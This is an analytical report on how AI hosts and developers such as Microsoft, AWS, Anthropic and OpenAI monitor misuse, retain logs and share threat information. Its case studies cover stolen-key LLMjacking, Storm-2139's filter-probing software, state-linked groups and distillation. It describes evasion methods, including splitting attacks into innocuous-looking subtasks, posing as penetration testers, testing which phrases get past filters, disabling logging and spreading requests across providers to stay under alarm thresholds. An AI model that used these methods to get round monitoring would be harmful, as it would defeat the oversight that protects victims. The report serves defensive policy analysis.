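Automated systems may still review each request from an approved customer as it passes through. If they detect severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft presumably keeps some record of earlier flags to recognise recurring abuse, but its documentation doesn't describe one.

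Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. If the chemistry app had modified monitoring, an AI reviewer could check the student's seventh question when he sent it. But if that question made the first six look suspicious, nobody at Microsoft could go back and read them.

Microsoft's exemption is harder to get than Google's, which is automatic for customers with a master agreement. It also brings extra duties, because Microsoft treats modified monitoring as a Limited Access Service. The customer must:

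- register its intended use and keep to it;
- answer requests to confirm its details within ten business days;
- provide any further information that Microsoft needs within 30 business days.

Microsoft may suspend a customer without advance notice for breaking these terms. Microsoft has less evidence about the conversations of a customer exempt from monitoring, but more about that customer's business, as long as the customer told the truth on the form.

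Customers can check whether the exemption is working in their account settings, where `ContentLogging` is `false` for approved accounts. Preview versions of models may follow different rules. Under its general preview terms, Microsoft may store text to look for abuse, and its employees may read flagged data unless the product's own documentation or terms provide otherwise.

### What OpenAI learns from Foundry

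Microsoft states on its data page that prompts and outputs from direct models are "NOT available to OpenAI" and that these models don't interact with any service OpenAI operates. In March 2025, Microsoft also told customers that it did not share logs with model developers.

This rules out OpenAI reading the chemistry student's questions. It is less clear whether Microsoft could tell OpenAI that it had suspended a named customer for trying to write malware, because the message need not contain any of the customer's text and Microsoft's published documents neither provide for it nor forbid it. The two companies do exchange some information about misuse, since they have published joint reports on hackers who misused AI.

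OpenAI also seems to have less influence over individual customers on Foundry than on Google's platform. Google sends requests for zero data retention to OpenAI for approval, but customers who want modified monitoring on Foundry apply to Microsoft, whose instructions do not mention OpenAI.

### Whose usage policy applies

Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct and its acceptable use policy both apply to GPT models on Foundry. Version 2.0 of the code, from April 2025, prohibits malware campaigns, support for terrorism and many other uses. Customers must also take steps to detect fraudulent users and give people a way to report abuse. A company whose chemistry app had no controls of its own could therefore break Microsoft's rules without doing anything malicious.

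Microsoft publishes extra terms for some direct models, but none for OpenAI's. Customers therefore don't appear to accept OpenAI's usage policy when they use GPT on Foundry, and the published terms give OpenAI no right to question or suspend them.

Customers who use Grok, a family of models from Elon Musk's company xAI, must follow xAI's acceptable use policy as well as Microsoft's rules. Microsoft's extra terms make xAI a third-party beneficiary, so it can enforce that policy even though the customer's contract is with Microsoft. But the promise to keep text from model developers also applies to xAI, so it can't search Foundry conversations for violations. It can object if it learns about misuse from a public post or a tip. Microsoft does the monitoring, and the extra terms don't explain how xAI could get a customer suspended.

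Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, requires more of customers. They must monitor their own end users for abuse and immediately cut off any user whom Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects of breaking the required user terms. Like xAI, Black Forest Labs would have to base its suspicion on something other than the text Foundry stores.

### Claude on Microsoft's computers

When customers used Claude through Foundry in April 2026, their text went to a service that Anthropic hosted and managed. Microsoft told them that Anthropic processed the data under its own terms, and referred them to Anthropic's documentation for questions about storage and screening for harmful content.

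Customers found it hard to learn what Anthropic kept. Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, asked about this on Microsoft's support forum on 29 April. A Microsoft moderator replied that public documents did not give the exact storage period and that the companies' commercial agreements might contain unpublished provisions. A week later, another moderator told Tanasa (2026), in *Antrophic models sold in Foundry Marketplace*, that Anthropic might keep text to detect abuse, typically for about seven to 30 days, and might keep flagged text for longer.

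Claude has also run on Microsoft's own servers since June. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that customers could choose between an Azure-hosted version and an Anthropic-hosted one. Anthropic confirmed in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it operates both.

| | GPT and Grok | Claude hosted on Azure | Claude hosted by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the computers | Microsoft | Microsoft | Anthropic or its suppliers |
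| Operates the model | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Checks text for misuse | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Customer accepts the developer's terms | Grok only | Yes | Yes |

According to the late November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, for the Azure-hosted arrangement, Anthropic keeps any stored text on Azure, including text that its safety systems have flagged for review. It keeps classifier scores, identifiers and usage data on its own systems outside Azure.

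Under this arrangement, as on Bedrock, Claude runs on the host's computers. On Bedrock, AWS keeps Anthropic out of the account that runs Claude and reviews Fable conversations itself, while on Azure, Anthropic operates the service and does the reviewing. Anthropic can therefore compare scores from Azure with those from its own service, and might notice the same customer trying a jailbreak on both.

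InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in July that flagged text could leave Azure so that Anthropic could review it. In November, Anthropic described the text as staying on Azure, but that may not satisfy a customer who objects to Anthropic's staff reading it. InfoQ also quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had banned Claude on Foundry because the service offered no European data zone. In late November, customers could still choose only worldwide processing or, for the Azure-hosted version, processing within the United States.

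Customers can ask for zero data retention, according to Microsoft's announcement. The Fable and Mythos models are available only in the Anthropic-hosted version and normally fall under the 30-day rule for Covered Models. Zero-retention customers who want to use them under that rule need a separate Azure subscription (a billing unit within the customer's account) because Anthropic sets retention for each subscription as a whole.

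### What Microsoft can still see

Microsoft manages the web address that receives requests to Claude, along with sign-in and billing, so it can tell which account used Claude and how much. Microsoft could use this information to spot some stolen keys, but its Claude page includes no commitment to do so.

The requests pass through Microsoft's address on their way to Anthropic's service, so Microsoft may be technically able to inspect them. It probably does not run its usual abuse monitoring on them, because it describes that system as covering direct models and refers customers with questions about screening to Anthropic.

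In the April version of its Claude page, Microsoft told customers that it "will share" their contact and transaction details with Anthropic, including how much they use the model. Anthropic should therefore know who its Foundry customers are, but Microsoft's stated reason for sharing the details is to let Anthropic contact customers, not to address abuse. AWS's equivalent clause permits such sharing but doesn't commit AWS to it.

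Customers can see more than Microsoft's platform staff can if they use Azure's logging tools, which can record requests and responses. Anthropic recommends keeping at least the last 30 days of logs.

### One account, two models

In a hypothetical example, an employee at a software firm wants to write ransomware. He sends 80 versions of a forbidden request from the firm's Azure subscription in one day. Half go to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Microsoft offers on Foundry, and half to the Azure-hosted version of Claude Opus 5.5. The firm has the ordinary monitoring for both models.

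| | 40 requests to GPT-6 Astra | 40 requests to Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text and flags | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Possible human reviewers | Microsoft's staff | Anthropic's staff |
| Account and usage | Microsoft | Microsoft and Anthropic |
| Usage policy | Microsoft's | Microsoft's and Anthropic's |
| Complete log, if turned on | The firm | The firm |

Microsoft's pattern software would probably give the GPT requests a high score, since it treats repeated jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. Anthropic's classifiers could detect the same behaviour in the other 40 requests. But if each company opened a case only after 50 flagged attempts in a day, neither would investigate, even though a reviewer with both sets would count 80 attempts.

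Microsoft's Code of Conduct covers both sets of requests. The product terms treat marketplace models on Foundry as Microsoft services for the purposes of the Code, so the employee breaks Microsoft's rules with Claude as well as with GPT. But the Code doesn't give Microsoft access to the Claude conversations. It is also doubtful whether Microsoft's permission to run classifiers on "Microsoft AI Services" extends to Claude, because the product terms include Claude in that category only for the purposes of the Code.

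Under the Code, Microsoft also asks customers who suspect abuse to report it immediately, with evidence. An honest firm that found all 80 requests in its logs could bring the two sets together by sending them to Microsoft in one report. The published terms don't require Microsoft to forward such a report to Anthropic.

Anthropic and Microsoft could match their records of Claude requests, because each response carries an identifier for Anthropic's systems and another for Microsoft's. An investigator could use these to connect Anthropic's flags to the right Azure account, then check whether Microsoft had flagged that account's use of GPT. The companies' private agreement may provide for this, but they describe the identifiers only as a tool for support and debugging.

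Microsoft could stop the whole attack without reading anything sent to Claude, because using Claude on Foundry requires an active Azure subscription and Microsoft can suspend a subscription in which it detects abuse. If Microsoft suspended only the firm's access to direct models, the employee could keep using Claude. Anthropic, acting alone, could presumably stop Claude from answering, but the employee could still use GPT. If the firm had set up a second subscription to use Fable, suspending the first might leave Fable available.

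## Stolen cloud accounts used to run AI models

A thief with a company's cloud credentials can run expensive AI models on that company's account. The company gets the bill, and the thief's requests appear in the cloud platform's records under the company's name. In 2024 security researchers watched thieves do this with Claude on Bedrock, and Microsoft sued a group that it accused of doing the same with an OpenAI image model on Azure. AWS and Microsoft each noticed some of the misuse themselves. No published account of these cases describes Anthropic or OpenAI noticing the misuse first.

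### Why thieves want these accounts

Thieves usually look for an access key, a code that identifies a program's account to the cloud platform. Programmers sometimes leave keys by mistake in code they publish on sites such as GitHub, and thieves search those sites automatically. They used to exploit stolen AWS keys mainly to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. By October 2024, Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, had become one of the first services they tried, according to *When AI Gets Hijacked*, a study of such thefts by the security company Permiso.

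Thieves most often use stolen accounts to run a chat service at the victim's expense. The thief sets up a server that takes requests from subscribers and uses a stolen key to pass them to Bedrock or a similar platform. The subscribers pay the thief and never see the key. Some of them cannot buy access legitimately because a developer has banned them or they live in a country under sanctions.

When thieves run models through a stolen cloud account, the host's account records identify the victim as the user. Thieves can also falsify other records. In 2024 AWS required customers to fill in a form about their company and intended use before they could run some models. The thieves Permiso watched filled it in themselves if the victim had not, and they often gave the same Brazilian web address for the company's site. If the host suspends the account, the victim loses service, while whoever is selling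 the stolen access can switch to another stolen key.

### What Sysdig saw on Bedrock

The security company Sysdig named the practice "LLMjacking", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. *LLMjacking* (Brucato 2024), published in May, describes thieves who took cloud credentials from a web application with a known security flaw and then tried to use Claude on Bedrock. Their software could test credentials against ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure, Google's platform, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It checked what each credential could reach and, where possible, whether the account's owner was logging prompts, without sending the models any real questions.

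Brucato estimated the most that a thief could cost a victim in a day, using Bedrock's limits and prices for Claude 2:

- Maximum use in one region: 500,000 tokens a minute.
- Cost at an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens: $8 a minute.
- Cost in four regions over 24 hours: $8 × 1,440 × 4, or $46,080.

A thief running at the limit would also leave the victim unable to use the model for its own work.

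Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for the newer Claude 3 Opus. It also described more than 85,000 requests that thieves had sent to Bedrock over several months. They usually sent hundreds a day, but on 11 July they sent 61,000 in three hours, and on 24 July another 15,000. A customer monitoring usage counts would see a jump like that immediately, while one who checked its bill once a day would find out only after the three-hour surge was over.

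Some of the thieves did not check whether logging was on, so Sysdig could read their prompts. About 95% of the prompts involved role-playing, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a fictional character, and most of these conversations were sexual.

Another user was a student in Russia who wanted help with a university project, a chatbot that would give students their timetables and marks. There was no reason for a classifier to flag this text, because the only problems were who sent the request and who was paying for it. The requests seem to have reached Bedrock through a server outside Russia, so the network address would not have revealed the student's location either. Sysdig worked it out from names in the prompt.

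These figures probably describe the less careful thieves. Brucato found that one widely used program for reselling access does not use an AWS key if logging is on. Someone using Claude to prepare a serious attack has more reason to check for logging than someone running a role-play service, so the share of serious misuse among all thefts could be higher than in Sysdig's sample.

Neither Sysdig study mentions AWS stepping in, so they are little help in judging how quickly a host reacts.

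### A key leaked on purpose

Permiso's experiment gives a better idea of that. The company had first seen thieves misuse Bedrock at a client in February 2024. Several other cases followed, nearly always after someone had exposed a key on GitHub. None of the affected clients had turned on logging of prompts and outputs, so Permiso could not tell what the thieves wanted.

In June 2024 Permiso therefore set up an AWS account as bait, turned on the log and put a working key on GitHub.

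| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Researchers publish the key. Thieves try it within minutes. AWS finds it too and emails a warning |
| 1 August | AWS sends a second warning and restricts the key, but leaves Bedrock open |
| 5 August | One user's requests rise into the thousands |
| 6 August | AWS blocks the account's use of Bedrock and notifies the owner |
| 15 August | Researchers report the misuse to AWS and Anthropic, and give Anthropic the logs |
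| 21 August | Researchers give AWS the logs |
| 2 October | AWS adds Bedrock to the services that it blocks for exposed keys |

Thieves working from 12 networks tried to use Bedrock during those six weeks. Over two days, Bedrock answered more than 75,000 requests made through the account, nearly all from one IP address in Moldova. Almost all the requests were sexual, and a small share described the sexual abuse of children. AWS blocked the account about 35 hours after the surge began and 42 days after the first misuse.

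The two days cost $3,500, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2024). That is less than five cents a request and far below Sysdig's worst case, but still a large bill for a small company that has never used Bedrock.

Even with the full text, Permiso could not determine who ran the service. Almost every character name it looked up also appeared on one commercial chatbot site, but anyone could have copied those characters. The site told Krebs on Security that it ran its own models and took no part in such attacks.

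### Amazon's reply

AWS told Krebs on Security that its services were working as designed and that the researchers had "deliberately disregarded security best practices". AWS said it quickly found the exposed key and warned the researchers, who chose to do nothing, and that it then detected suspicious activity and stopped it without their help.

Permiso's figure of 42 days applies to a customer who ignores warnings. Such customers surely exist, but an ordinary customer who read the first email could have cancelled the key the same day, before the chat service arrived.

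The reply is less convincing about the restriction AWS placed on the key on 1 August. AWS knew by then that the key was public, and it blocked anyone using the key from actions such as starting new servers. But the restriction did not cover Bedrock, and the surge began four days later. AWS extended the restriction to Bedrock on 2 October, the day before Permiso published its study. If it had covered Bedrock in August, nobody could have used the restricted key to make the 75,000 requests.

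AWS has not explained what led to the block on 6 August. The timing suggests the number of requests triggered it, and nothing in Permiso's account suggests that AWS acted on what the thieves had written. In 2024 AWS told customers that Bedrock stored no prompts or outputs. AWS got the thieves' text from Permiso 15 days after the block.

Anthropic also got the text from Permiso. By then AWS had known of the misuse for at least nine days, but the published timeline doesn't mention AWS telling Anthropic anything. On 3 September Anthropic confirmed that it knew about the jailbreaks the thieves had used and was working on fixes. AWS said the jailbreaks weren't specific to its version of Claude. AWS could therefore stop the account, but only Anthropic could make the model harder to jailbreak, and in this case Anthropic depended on an outside company for examples.

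### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content on Azure, which led it to discover that the keys were stolen, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). It attributes the activity to a group it calls Storm-2139, or FizzDogg. Its description of the group consists of allegations in a civil case, and no court is known to have tested them at trial.

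The group allegedly took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft did not know exactly how, but later wrote that the group had collected credentials that customers had exposed publicly. Some members wrote software that let people without technical skills create images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image model. Others ran servers that forwarded the requests using stolen keys. Users created thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

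The complaint doesn't explain what first drew Microsoft's attention, which could have been a classifier, a customer report or a forum post. It does describe records that AWS did not have in the Permiso case. At the time, Microsoft stored all prompts and outputs from its OpenAI service for up to 30 days, and victims did not have to turn anything on.

This had limits. If Microsoft deleted everything after 30 days, then when it began to investigate, it could look back only to late June. It stored nothing for customers approved to switch off abuse monitoring, so a key stolen from one of them would have left much less evidence. Three of the unidentified defendants also seem to have used stolen access without creating anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so they, like the student in Russia, were unlikely to set off a classifier.

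Microsoft cut off the unauthorised access and, in December 2024, sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. The seizure became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

The lawsuit also helped Microsoft identify members of the group. After the court papers became public, some members blamed one another, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers with accusations, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names in case prosecutors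 wanted to investigate them. It was preparing to refer members of the group to police in several countries.

According to undated slides published by NCSL, an association of American state legislatures, Microsoft also replaced 379 stolen keys, told the affected customers, added new ways to detect fraud and abuse, improved its monitoring of public online discussion, and reported abusive images and prompts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The number of keys gives some idea of the scale, since the bait account in Permiso's study had only one key.

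The case has no announced outcome. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations through June 2026, mentions the court order and seizure but no judgment, arrest or conviction for Storm-2139. It does report arrests or prison sentences for two other groups. Microsoft has therefore shown that it can disrupt such a group through the courts, but not that anyone involved in this case has been punished.

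### What is public about OpenAI's part

OpenAI made the image model and some of its safeguards, but it is not a party to the lawsuit. Microsoft alleges that the group targeted OpenAI and AWS, among other companies, and stored the finished images on AWS servers. The complaint quotes OpenAI's content policy and describes how OpenAI removed the most explicit images from DALL·E's training data. It does not mention OpenAI investigating any of the misuse, or Microsoft warning OpenAI about it.

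OpenAI had good reason to want a warning, because a phrase that got past the filters on Azure might also have worked on OpenAI's own service. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported that the group's software showed users how Microsoft's and OpenAI's filters reacted to a prompt, so they could work out which phrases to avoid. CyberScoop later wrote that the images broke both companies' rules.

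Microsoft left the prompts and images out of its court filings to avoid spreading them, so OpenAI could not have learned the successful phrases from the filings. The companies may well have talked privately. Teiss, a security news site, reported signs that the group had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Bedrock and Google's platform, so OpenAI may also have had its own evidence.

### How common the thefts are now

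Nobody has published a reliable count of stolen cloud accounts used to run AI models. In the 2024 study, Sysdig reported that thieves' requests rose tenfold during July and that the number of network addresses they used doubled over the first half of the year. But those figures cover only the activity one company could see, and about 90% of the requests came on two days.

More recent reports show that the thefts have continued and can be very expensive. *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」* (三村, September 2026) describes a case that the security company Fortinet confirmed. The thief used a long-lasting AWS key with full administrator rights to run paid models on Bedrock.

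*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, Google's investigations business, reports fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and underground markets for credentials that give access to AI models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) says the findings come from break-ins at banks and other financial firms, retailers, technology companies and transport companies, on several clouds and several developers' services. It also says some victims ran up more than $100,000 in a day. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* gives a much faster rate of $100,000 "in minutes".

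Actual bills have therefore reached the level that Sysdig estimated in 2024. But Mandiant's cases probably overstate the typical loss, because a company is more likely to call in investigators over a six-figure bill than a $3,500 one.

AWS has added Bedrock to its restrictions on exposed keys. It also published an entry on this kind of theft in its catalogue of attacks in October 2024 and updated it in May 2025. In the entry, AWS advises customers to watch for requests to raise their Bedrock limits, which a thief may make in order to use more. AWS also encourages customers to use credentials that expire instead of long-lasting keys. Doing so would have reduced the risk in the Fortinet case, but customers have to make the change themselves.

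### Who noticed, and who had to turn on the log

| Case | Who noticed | What gave it away | Who had the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts from Permiso's clients | Not published | Not published | Probably only the thieves |
| Surges on Bedrock in July 2024 | Outside researchers | Usage records and prompts | The researchers |
| Key leaked on purpose | AWS | The key on a public site, then probably the number of requests | The researchers |
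| Storm-2139 | Microsoft | Prohibited images | Microsoft |

By default, AWS keeps a 90-day record of account activity that shows the account's owner which identity called which model, and when. The record doesn't include prompts or outputs. To capture those, the owner must turn on the separate log described earlier, which AWS treats as the customer's responsibility.

Many victims have no reason to log Bedrock conversations because they have never used Bedrock, and AWS notes that thieves rarely turn on the log themselves. These victims can at least recognise the theft easily, unlike the bank in the earlier example, because any use of Bedrock is suspicious.

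Logging also helps to prevent theft. Ian Ahl of Permiso told Krebs on Security that at least some thieves ignore accounts with logging on because they don't want anyone to see what they are doing. Sysdig saw other thieves switch the log off, using stolen credentials that had permission to change it. The owner could still see from the basic activity record that someone had used the models, but the text of later requests was not recorded. A careful customer would give permission to change the log only to a few administrators, and not to the keys that ordinary programs use.

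AWS has good reasons to leave the log off until a customer asks for it. The log would fill customers' storage with confidential text, at their expense, and give thieves something else to steal. But an investigation may then depend on a choice the victim made, or never thought about, months before the theft. Anthropic's terms require the victim to report the compromised account, but the victim may not be able to say what the thief did.

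Whether the victim has turned on logging matters less with the Fable models, because AWS normally stores those conversations either way. A thief with full administrator rights might be able to turn on the setting these models require, but AWS would then have a copy of every request. If the thief uses Claude Opus 4.8 instead and the victim's log is off, the text of the conversations is lost.

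## Misuse campaigns spread over several providers

In an invented example, three hosts each raise an alarm when one account sends 500 related requests in 30 days. An attacker who wants to break into a shipping company's network opens an account with each host and sends 400 requests from each account. Every request is a small programming task related to that network.

- Requests in total: 3 × 400, or 1,200.
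- Most that any one host sees: 400, which is 100 short of the alarm.

No alarm sounds, although the attacker has sent more than twice as many requests as one host would have tolerated. Each host could lower its alarm threshold to 167 requests, which would catch anyone who split 500 requests among the three. But that would also flag many more ordinary programmers, and the attacker could still avoid detection by spreading the work over more providers.

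### What the hosts would have to share

Request counts alone would not connect the three accounts. Suppose each host has 2,000 accounts that sent between 300 and 499 related requests that month, nearly all of them innocent. If the hosts exchanged only these counts, they could pair any account at one host with any account at another:

- Possible pairs: 3 × 2,000 × 2,000, or 12 million.
- Smallest combined count for any pair: 600, which is above the alarm.
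- Pairs that really belong to the attacker: 3.

Every pair of accounts would set off the alarm, so the counts can't show which accounts belong together. Anonymised totals like those AWS once described for Bedrock would help even less, because they don't separate one account from another.

To detect a campaign spread over several providers, the hosts need something that appears in more than one company's records. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites a list from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of four kinds of information that companies could share to stop the copying of their models. The same kinds of information would help with misuse campaigns.

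| Information | How it could connect the accounts | How the attacker could avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | One payment card pays for two accounts | Use a different card for each |
| Network origin | Requests come from the same server | Send them through different servers |
| Behaviour | The accounts work the same hours on the same target | Vary the hours and the order of tasks |
| Hashed prompts | The same prompt produces the same code | Reword the prompt |

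A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two hosts with the same prompt get the same code, so they can find the match without showing each other the prompt. But changing a single letter changes the code, so comparing ordinary hashes wouldn't catch an attacker who rewords each request.

A host that stores no text would also have to calculate the hash while it handles the request. AWS, for example, does not keep prompts sent to Claude Opus 4.8, so it could not hash them later.

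The harder problem is that none of the three hosts has a reason to warn the others. A host that shares only confirmed misuse would share nothing, because all three accounts are below the threshold that triggers an alert. To find those three accounts, the hosts would have to compare information about 6,000.

Even if the attacker used the same model at every host, its developer might not see enough to connect the accounts. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic would probably see only the 400 requests sent through Microsoft Foundry, where it operates Claude itself. If the attacker used a different developer's model at each host, no developer could see more than a third of the requests.

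### Microsoft's warning to OpenAI in 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had stopped five state-linked hacking groups from using OpenAI's services. Two of the groups were Chinese, and the others were from Iran, North Korea and Russia.

Microsoft noticed the campaigns first. Its security researchers track more than 300 hacking groups and know some of the servers they use. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the researchers collected data on activity from these servers and shared it with OpenAI, which could then look for misuse on its own platform. OpenAI closed the accounts it had identified, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Neither company published the number of accounts or requests, or the date Microsoft first contacted OpenAI.

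Many of the groups' requests were ordinary. They asked for translations, help with faulty code and publicly available facts, and the Russian group asked about satellite communications and radar. Some requests were more suspicious, such as text for deceptive emails, and one Chinese group asked for malicious code, which the model refused to write. A classifier would probably not have flagged the rest. The groups were identified through the servers, much as the Russian student on a stolen Bedrock account was identified through names in the prompts.

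Microsoft's warning to OpenAI is the clearest published case of a host warning a developer about particular users. But Microsoft was acting as a security company that tracks hackers, and its warning did not depend on monitoring Azure customers. Both companies describe misuse of OpenAI's services, and neither mentions traffic to OpenAI's models on Azure.

Microsoft has also publicly promised that when it detects a hacking group using another provider's AI service, it "will promptly notify the service provider and share relevant data". The provider can then check the evidence and apply its own policies. This promise is a published principle and not a contract term, but it is a stronger commitment than anything in the contracts between the hosts and their customers.

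The promise seems to cover Claude on Foundry, because Anthropic operates that service. GPT models on Foundry are Microsoft's own service, so Microsoft promises to act against the group but doesn't specifically promise to tell OpenAI. The principles concern identified state groups and the criminal organisations that Microsoft tracks, so they probably don't cover an unknown employee who tries the same jailbreak on two models from one Foundry account.

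### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful break-ins.

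The hackers used Claude Code inside software that divided each attack into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. One task might be to list the services on a network, and another to test whether a password worked. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps.

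Anthropic noticed the campaign because it went on for so long. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. If the group had split its work equally among three companies, each would have seen attacks on about ten targets. That might still have been enough for them to notice, but the pattern would have taken longer to become obvious.

Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also notified industry partners, but has not named them or said when it did so. It published its report in November, about two months after detection.

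Anthropic doesn't mention Bedrock, Google's platform or Foundry in its account of the campaign. The accounts were probably on Anthropic's own service, since the company could examine their activity and ban them directly. If the group had also used Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic would not have had those conversations, and AWS was not yet storing them either.

Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude, so it can't rule out that the group used other companies' models for other parts of the attack. A warning to OpenAI or Google could have helped them check, but it is unclear whether either was among the partners Anthropic notified.

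### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, using accounts opened under false pretences.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, for each company:

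- DeepSeek: more than 150,000.
- Moonshot AI: more than 3.4 million.
- MiniMax: more than 13 million.

The companies used about 24,000 accounts in all, averaging roughly 670 exchanges each. Anthropic did not publish how long the campaigns lasted, but a programmer could easily send that many requests in a few weeks. The prompts looked ordinary too. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic found this prompt suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

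Anthropic connected the accounts mainly through information other than the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same people and behaviour on their own platforms.

Anthropic describes resellers that spread requests used to copy its models across its own service and third-party cloud platforms, so that they can replace any account Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers.

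Anthropic has not said how many of the 16 million exchanges passed through a cloud platform, which platforms were involved, or how it detected that traffic. It could not have read conversations on Bedrock. It might have used account and usage information from AWS, or AWS might have been one of the companies that confirmed its findings. If resellers used Bedrock heavily, the real number could be higher than Anthropic's figure.

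By the time it published the report, Anthropic was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud companies and the authorities, but the report gives no dates for the first warnings. Speed would have mattered with MiniMax, whose campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A host that received a list of accounts a week later would have missed this change.

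The sharing may not have stopped later copying. According to Just Security, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, has accused Moonshot of also distilling Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Fable came out more than three months after Anthropic's report.

| | State-linked groups | Espionage with Claude | Copying of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2024 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
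| Scale | Five groups | About 30 targets | More than 16 million exchanges |
| Who noticed | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some confirmation from other companies |
| Who received information | OpenAI | Authorities, industry partners and some targets | AI companies, cloud companies and authorities |
| When they received it | Not published | Some within ten days; no date for partners | By 23 February 2026 |
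| Traffic through other companies' clouds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, amount not published |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that AI companies fund to work on safety. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so all three hosts belong to it. In March 2025 it announced that every member had signed an agreement on sharing information about risks from the most advanced models.

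The agreement is voluntary. It covers only serious risks to public safety and national security, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, with details of the people or servers involved;
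- dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help develop weapons.

The agreement clearly covers jailbreaks and the use of stolen credentials to run a model. It less clearly covers the attacker in the split campaign. He pays for his accounts and asks for small tasks that the model will carry out, so he may not be gaining unauthorised access or manipulating the model. A broad reading of "threats" would include him, since his purpose breaks the hosts' rules.

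Frontier Model Forum members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving detection systems and profiling attackers. The list doesn't expressly mention suspending a customer whom another member has identified, although a member could presumably use the information to find and investigate the customer's account.

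There is some evidence that members use the agreement. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. In May it credited the sharing with specific improvements at member companies. It has not published how many warnings there were, which companies sent them, or an example of a warning that helped a host identify a customer.

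Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the work, who said in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described narrower cooperation in testimony that Just Security quotes. He said members had to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Both accounts can be true if the companies compare signs of copying but decide separately how to respond.

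Many developers are outside the agreement. In August 2026, neither SpaceX's AI business, which makes Grok, nor any startup or smaller company was a member. The Forum planned to try sharing with other advanced AI companies, but a host that found misuse of Grok or a Cohere model could not assume that the developer was part of this channel.

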